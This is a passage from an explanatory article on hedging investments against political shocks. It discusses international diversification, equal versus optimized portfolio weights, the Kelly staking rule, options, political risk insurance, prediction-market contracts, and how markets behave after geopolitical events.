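| United States | +22% | −52% | −38% |
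| France | −41% | −40% | −41% |
| Germany | −88% | −26% | −43% |
| Japan | −96% | −49% | −41% |
| World | −12% | −47% | −41% |

An investor who put everything into German or Japanese shares at the start of 1939 had lost nearly all of it ten years later. One who divided the money equally among the five countries lost about 34%, ignoring changes in exchange rates. Investing only in Britain or the United States would have been better, but nobody could be sure in 1939 which countries would lose the war. Evidence Investor's *Is it safe to stay invested when the world feels this uncertain?* (2026) gives the American gain as 24%, citing the same researchers, a difference too small to matter. The figures for continental losses may be a bigger problem, because Le Bris and Hautcoeur argue in *A Challenge to Triumphant Optimists?* that these long-run figures overstate European shareholders' returns,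 especially in France.

Holding shares for a long time is no substitute for spreading money across countries. The longest period over which American shares lost money after inflation was 16 years, but in France, Germany and Japan such periods have exceeded 50 years. Shareholders in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 lost everything. Investors may also be unable to sell, since all 23 markets studied closed at some point, mostly during wars. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Moscow stock market shut for about a month and foreigners could not sell. MSCI then removed Russian shares from its widely used emerging-markets index at a price of practically zero. A fund that followed the index lost about 3%, while a fund that held only Russian shares lost nearly everything.

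Spreading money across countries helps much less when a political event hurts every country at once. The oil embargo of October 1973 raised costs in all the countries that imported oil, and shares fell in all five of the markets in the table. A fund that follows the world index is also less spread out than it sounds, because American shares make up about 62% of the value of the world's stock markets (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026). A shock that starts in Washington therefore hits most of the fund directly. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, the source of that figure, also reports that the markets of rich and poorer countries now move together more closely than they used to, as do shares and bonds.

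They still think investors benefit from spreading their money across different assets and countries. From 1974 to 2025, investors in the vast majority of the 32 markets studied got a better return for their risk from global shares than from domestic ones, provided they hedged against exchange rate changes. Since 1900, a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds has never lost more than half its value after inflation, although shares and bonds have each lost over 70% several times.

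Investors who worry mainly about their own country's politics have a reason to leave some foreign holdings unhedged, because a political shock at home can weaken the home currency. The day after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, the pound fell by about 8% against the dollar, and the FTSE 250, an index of mostly domestic British companies, fell by 7%. A British investor who held American shares without a currency hedge was partly protected, because those shares were worth more in pounds. In ordinary years, the drawback of this exposure is added volatility. Dimson and colleagues found that currency movements added about six percentage points on average to the yearly volatility of foreign shares and bonds.

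### Equal weights or calculated ones?

After choosing which countries to hold, an investor must decide how much to put in each. The standard method comes from the economist Harry Markowitz, who showed in 1952 how to find the mix with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. It requires estimates of each holding's average return, its volatility, and how closely it moves with every other holding, which makes 350 estimates for 25 holdings. The calculation tends to put the most money into the holdings that did best in the sample, and they may only have been lucky.

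In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 versions of mean-variance optimization with putting the same amount into every asset. They chose each portfolio using past data and judged it on later data. Across seven datasets, none of the 14 was consistently better than equal weights on measures such as the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above cash divided by volatility. They estimated that the optimized weights would need about 250 years of monthly data to outperform equal weights for a portfolio of 25 American assets, and about 500 years for 50 assets.

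*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the test with data up to 2023. More of the methods now beat equal weights in at least one data set, but none did so in all of them. One data set consists of eight countries' share indexes and a world index, which is close to the decision here. In that data, equal weights had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.092, compared with 0.044 for the standard method using the previous ten years of data. The best mix chosen with hindsight had 0.273, so the potential gain was large, but the standard method could not find that mix in advance.

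Two approaches that do not need estimates of returns did better than equal weights in this data set. Choosing the mix with the lowest volatility gave a ratio of 0.148, and weighting markets by their size gave 0.114. The evidence for either is weak, because differences this large could fairly easily be due to chance, and both did worse than equal weights in the data on American industries.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the poor results of portfolio optimization on short samples rather than on the method. Five or ten years of returns can imply that shares will lose money forever, an assumption no sensible investor would use. They found that optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the samples were longer. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) repeated the argument in an article for State Street, a financial company that sells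 services to large investors. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimization.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the investor has good estimates. For political shocks, a longer sample may not help much, because thirty years of good data on Russian shares would not have included anything like March 2022. An investor with 20 equal holdings knows without any data that the seizure of one would mean a 5% loss. But equal weights have the same weakness as equal probabilities for every future on a list, because the result depends on what is on the list. An investor with equal holdings in 15 European countries and five Asian ones has made a large bet on Europe. Equal weights also put as much into a tiny market, which can be expensive to trade in, as into the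 American one. A simple compromise is to weight countries by size and set a maximum for any one of them.

### How much to stake on a forecast

Some investors want to act on a political forecast because they think the market has mispriced the outcome. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much of their capital people in this position should stake for it to grow as fast as possible over many bets.

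An investor can buy a contract for $0.40 that pays $1 if an event happens, and thinks the event has a 60% chance. The Kelly rule is to stake (p − c)/(1 − c) of the capital, where p is the probability and c is the price. Here that is 0.20/0.60, or one third. If the event happens, the contracts pay 2.5 times the stake and the capital grows by half. If it does not, the investor loses the stake and has two thirds of the capital left.

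If the true probability is only 50%, the investor still has an advantage, since the contract costs $0.40 and is worth $0.50. But wins and losses will be equally common, and a win followed by a loss multiplies the capital by 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, so the capital doesn't grow over time even though each bet is favorable. Staking half as much, or one sixth of the capital, multiplies it by 1.25 after a win and by 5/6 after a loss, so it still grows.

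| True probability | Typical growth per bet, staking one third | Typical growth per bet, staking one sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 40% | −7.8% | −2.0% |

Halving the stake reduces growth by about a quarter if the investor's probability estimate is right. If the estimate is ten points too high, money grows with the halved stake but not with the full one. For this reason, many professional gamblers and investors bet half the amount the rule gives, or less.

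Betting half the Kelly stake is also sensible because the market price contains other people's information, so an investor should probably move some way from a private estimate towards the price. Someone who trusts both equally will settle on 50%, halfway between 60% and 40%, and the Kelly stake for 50% is one sixth. For contracts like this, betting a given fraction of the Kelly stake is the same as giving that much weight to one's own estimate and the rest to the price. An investor who has no reason to give a private estimate any weight should bet nothing.

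The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the rule, arguing that growing as fast as possible in the long run is only one goal and that a more cautious person can reasonably want to bet less. Even when the 60% estimate is right, an investor who bets the full stake has about a 6% chance of losing the first three bets, which would leave only 30% of the capital. The rule also assumes a long series of separate bets, but political bets are few and often related. Contracts on five close Senate races, for example, may all depend on one national swing. An investor should add up the stakes on related contracts and treat them as one bet.

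### Options

An investor who wants to hedge usually starts with options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose someone owns €10 million of shares and buys a one-month put that lets them sell at today's prices. If the market drops by 15% after an election, the option pays €1.5 million. If the market rises, the option expires unused and the investor loses the price paid for it, perhaps €180,000.

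Political events make options more expensive. *The Price of Political Uncertainty* (Kelly, Pastor and Veronesi, 2014) studied share options in 20 countries, with data that mostly start between 2002 and 2006 and end in 2012. It compared options that covered the date of a national election or global summit with similar options that expired just before the event or began just after it. The dates were known well ahead, so a sudden change in the economy could not have caused the events.

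One-month options to sell at the current price cost about 5.1% more when they covered a political event. Options that paid out only after a fall of 5% cost 9.6% more, and those that paid out only after a fall of 10% cost 16% more. For the investor with €10 million, covering an election with options at the current price adds only about €9,000 to the ordinary cost of €180,000.

Hedges are most expensive when most people want them. The extra charge was about 8% when the economy was weak and 1% when it was strong, and it was higher when polls were close. It also rose in other countries. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers report that just before the 2012 Greek elections, which could have led Greece to leave the euro, the extra volatility built into options across Europe was five times its average, with the largest effects in Spain and Italy.

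An expensive option may still be worth its price, because shares may move more around elections. But the researchers also found that implied volatility exceeded the volatility that followed by more than usual around political events. On average, buyers paid more than the protection turned out to be worth. The sample contains only a few real crises, so it may understate how much the protection would pay in a very bad one.

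Options leave investors exposed in several ways. They expire, so an investor whose option covers only an election has no protection if the shock comes in the coalition talks six weeks later. Options on an index do not cover the particular shares someone owns. An option also pays out only if its seller can meet the obligation. On an exchange, a clearing house stands between the two sides and collects deposits from sellers as their losses grow. In a private deal with a bank, the buyer bears the risk that the bank fails, perhaps because of the same shock.

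### The cost of standing protection

Investors who can't predict the date of a shock sometimes buy puts all the time. This has been expensive because, over the long run, options on American shares have usually implied more volatility than the shares went on to have. A one-month put at the current price costs roughly 0.115 times its implied yearly volatility. If volatility turns out two percentage points lower than implied, the buyer has overpaid by 0.23% of the portfolio in one month, or nearly 3% over a year if the gap persists. In 2018 Dimson and colleagues expected shares to beat cash by only about 3.5% a year.

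Buying puts regularly also protects poorly against a slow decline. Suppose an investor buys a new option each month that pays only if shares fall more than 5% below their price at the time of purchase. If shares fall by 3% a month for ten months, the portfolio loses 26% and no option ever pays. In 2017 Roni Israelov of the investment firm AQR, which sells other ways of reducing risk, found that owning fewer shares usually protected better than this kind of programme for the same loss of return. Someone who sells a quarter of their shares turns a 40% fall into a 30% one and, on the forecast of 3.5%, gives up about 0.9% a year in return.

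Sellers of crash protection reply that their product lets clients hold more in shares the rest of the time. One of them, Universa, told its clients that it had earned more than 3,600% in March 2020, when markets crashed at the start of the Covid pandemic. That figure covers only the small amount that clients had put into the hedge, and one month's return is a poor guide to results over decades of paying premiums. Investors can also find it hard to keep paying until a crash comes. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, ended most of its protection a few months before the 2020 crash because of the cost and, according to press reports, missed a payout of more than $1 billion.

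### Political risk insurance

A company that owns a mine or factory abroad cannot sell it quickly, and share options will not help if a government seizes it. Political risk insurance covers this kind of loss. Policies typically pay if a government takes the property, breaks a contract, or stops the owner from converting profits into foreign currency and moving them out of the country. They also typically cover damage to the site from war or rioting. Private insurers sell these policies, many of them through the Lloyd's market in London, as do public bodies such as the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency.

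Suppose an insurance policy covers €45 million of a €50 million factory and costs 1% of that cover, or €450,000, a year. Insurers usually leave about a tenth of the loss with the owner, so that the owner still tries to prevent it. The premium is more than the average yearly payout unless the chance of losing the factory is above 1% a year. The cover can also lower that chance, because governments that want loans from the World Bank have a reason not to seize a factory that one of its agencies has insured.

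The policies do not cover ordinary business losses, and they usually exclude tariffs, new taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. A government that wants a foreign owner out can delay permits and raise fees for years without doing anything that clearly counts as seizure. Insurers can also withdraw from a place that is becoming dangerous. Policies that cover ships against war usually let the insurer cancel with about a week's notice. Many also end automatically if war breaks out between any two of the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China, so owners may be unable to insure against a war between great powers.

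Even valid insurance claims can take years to be paid. In 2022 Western sanctions forced leasing companies to cancel their contracts with Russian airlines, which kept more than 400 foreign-owned planes. The companies claimed on their insurance, but insurers disputed whether the planes were lost and which policies applied. The High Court in London ruled for the companies in June 2025, in claims worth several billion dollars. A firm that needed the money in 2022 to repay its lenders could not have waited three years for it.

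### Event contracts

Prediction markets offer a more direct hedge. An importer who would lose $1 million if a new tariff took effect could buy contracts that pay $1 if it does. A contract bought for $0.20 would then gain $0.80, so the importer needs 1.25 million of them, at a cost of $250,000. The $1 million gain would cancel the loss if the tariff took effect, but the importer would lose the $250,000 if it did not.

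Unlike a share option, the contract pays even if the tariff doesn't move the stock market. But it pays a fixed sum, whatever the importer loses, and the money stays tied up until the question closes. Few markets have enough sellers for anyone to buy 1.25 million contracts near the quoted price. Contracts on unlikely events also tend to be overpriced. Under the correction in the Princeton thesis on Polymarket, a contract on an event with a true chance of 5% would trade at about 6.6 cents, so a hedger would pay about a third more than the average payout.

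The wording of a prediction market contract matters as much as its price. In March 2025 people had bet about $7 million on Polymarket on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The contract paid out as "yes", though the two governments had not signed anything. Polymarket settles disputed results by a vote among owners of a digital token, and one large owner had cast about a quarter of the votes. The company agreed that the result was unexpected but gave no refunds. An investor who had bet on "no" to hedge against the deal failing would have lost that bet even though no deal had been signed.

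Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket pay in full when they buy, so they depend on the exchange, rather than the other side of the bet, to have the money later. An American regulator supervises Kalshi's clearing house, while Polymarket's international exchange holds customers' money in a digital currency that software pays out. American law also lets the regulator ban contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, so there may be no supervised contract for some of the worst political events.

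### What markets do after a political shock

Investors who sell when the news turns bad are relying on prices to keep falling. Economists can test whether prices do so with an index of geopolitical risk. Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, built one from the share of articles in ten American, British and Canadian newspapers that discuss wars, terrorism and international tension. A computer looks for pairs of words, such as "war" within two words of "threat", and leaves out articles with words such as "movie" or "anniversary". The researchers checked the method against a sample of 7,000 articles, and against 44,000 front pages of the New York Times that people had scored by hand.

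The index was highest during the Gulf War, after the attacks of September 2001 and during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In American data from 1985 to 2019, sudden rises in the index were followed by lasting falls in investment, employment and share prices. Both threats and attacks did damage.

Dimson and colleagues found no link between the threats part of the index and the later return on world shares, either a month or a year ahead. This is compatible with the previous result, which seems to support selling. Share prices drop when the shock arrives and may stay lower, but someone who sells after reading about it sells at the lower price. After that, returns are on average about as good as at any other time.

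Some political shocks are much worse for investors than the average. Three of the six worst periods for the world's shareholders since 1900 began with geopolitical events: the two world wars and the oil shock of 1973–74. Anyone who sold when the oil embargo began would have avoided a large loss, but the news that week looked no worse than in many crises from which shares recovered within months. How uncertain people feel is a poor guide to how bad a crisis will be. Evidence Investor describes a study by the economist Michael Callen and colleagues, who had a language model read 11.95 million articles from the Times of London to measure how often the basic rules of politics seemed to be in question. The highest reading in 120 years came in 2019, during the deadlock over Brexit, while 1940 ranked fifth.

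British shares lost 17.2% after inflation in 1940 and gained 27.2% in 1941. Investors who held them throughout were about 5% ahead after two years, while those who sold at the end of 1940 and waited for better news missed the recovery. Cash also lost about a tenth of its buying power in 1940.

The tariffs of 2025 moved markets much faster. On 2 April President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, and over the next four trading days the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 12%. American government bonds, which often rise when shares fall, also lost value over the following week. On 9 April Trump paused most of the new tariffs for 90 days, and the index rose by 9.5% that day. By 2 May it was above its level before the announcement. An investor who sold on 8 April and bought back on 2 May ended up 12% poorer than one who did nothing. But the recovery depended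 on Trump changing his mind, which nobody could count on.

The war of 2026 followed a similar pattern until the summer. By 5 March, world shares had lost more than half of their January and February gains, according to UBS's *A look back in history to navigate uncertain markets* (2026). But The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq register best quarter since 2020* (2026) reports that April to June was the best quarter for American shares in six years, led by technology companies.

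Much of the gain came on a few days that nobody could have picked in advance. On 11 June the S&P 500 rose 1.8%, its best day in two months, after Trump called off a threat to bomb Iran that evening (AP's *Stocks have best day in months on hopes for oil transit deal* (2026)). Four days later the two countries reached a tentative deal, and the index rose another 1.7%, according to AP (2026). A person who sold because of the threat and waited for a deal before buying back would have missed both gains, which together came to 3.5%.

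International Business Times' *Concerns Over Escalating U.S.-Iran War Continue To Mount* (2026) describes a losing week for shares in late July on fears that the war would escalate. Less than two weeks later shares were at record highs, according to CBS News' *Dow soars 900 points on strong corporate earnings* (2026), and by November oil was above $100 again. An investor who traded on each turn would have had to time both the exit and the return correctly several times in one year. The war may still have hurt shares even as they reached record highs, because the boom in AI investment was pushing them up at the same time.

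Selling early is the right choice when the market may close or the loss may be permanent. Foreign owners of Russian shares who sold a week before the February 2022 invasion saved nearly all their money, while those who waited too long could not sell at any price. But investors who kept Russia to 3% of their portfolio could lose no more than that 3%, even if they failed to sell in time.

### When a hedge is worth its price

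Hedges usually cost more than they pay out on average, because the seller needs to make a profit. They can still be worth buying if the loss would be large enough to cripple the investor. The reasoning behind the Kelly rule can be used to calculate how much a hedge is worth. Suppose an investor has €10 million and faces a 5% chance of a political shock. The table shows the average loss and the most it would be worth paying for full cover if the aim is to make the capital grow as fast as possible over time.

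| Loss if the shock happens | Average loss | Most worth paying for full cover |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €50,000 | €53,000 |
| €2 million | €100,000 | €111,000 |
| €5 million | €250,000 | €341,000 |
| €8 million | €400,000 | €773,000 |

The investor should pay at most 11% above the average loss to protect against losing a fifth of the capital, and at most nearly double the average loss to protect against losing four fifths. An event contract that costs a third more than its average payout is therefore not worth buying against the €2 million loss, barely worth it against the €5 million loss and clearly worth it against the €8 million one. These figures depend on the 5% chance, which is a weak forecast. If the true chance were 2%, the investor should pay at most about €317,000 to protect against the €8 million loss.

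Investors can buy partial cover. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1963 that when insurance costs a fixed percentage more than its average payout, the best policy leaves the buyer to bear losses up to some amount and covers everything above it. Put options that pay only after a large fall work this way. They cost less than puts that pay from the first euro of loss, although elections raise their price by a larger percentage.

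A temporary loss can also become permanent if it forces an investor to sell. On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the price of its long-term bonds fell sharply. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to these bonds. Their lenders demanded cash, so the funds sold bonds, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands. A fund that held the same bonds without borrowing could have waited. The Bank of England had to step in on 28 September and bought £19.3 billion of bonds over the next two and a half weeks.

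Options might have protected the pension funds, but borrowing less or keeping more cash would have done so without a bet on the date. Smaller investors can also protect themselves without such a bet. Someone who has to pay for a house next year should not hold the deposit in shares, whatever the chance of a war, and then doesn't need to hedge it. Someone who will not touch the money for 20 years and holds shares in many countries can bear a 12% fall without doing anything. Protection is hardest for an owner whose wealth is mostly one factory in one country, because there may be no way to spread it. If a seizure would ruin the owner, insurance is worth buying even if it costs more than its average payout, provided that the owner can survive financially until the insurer pays.
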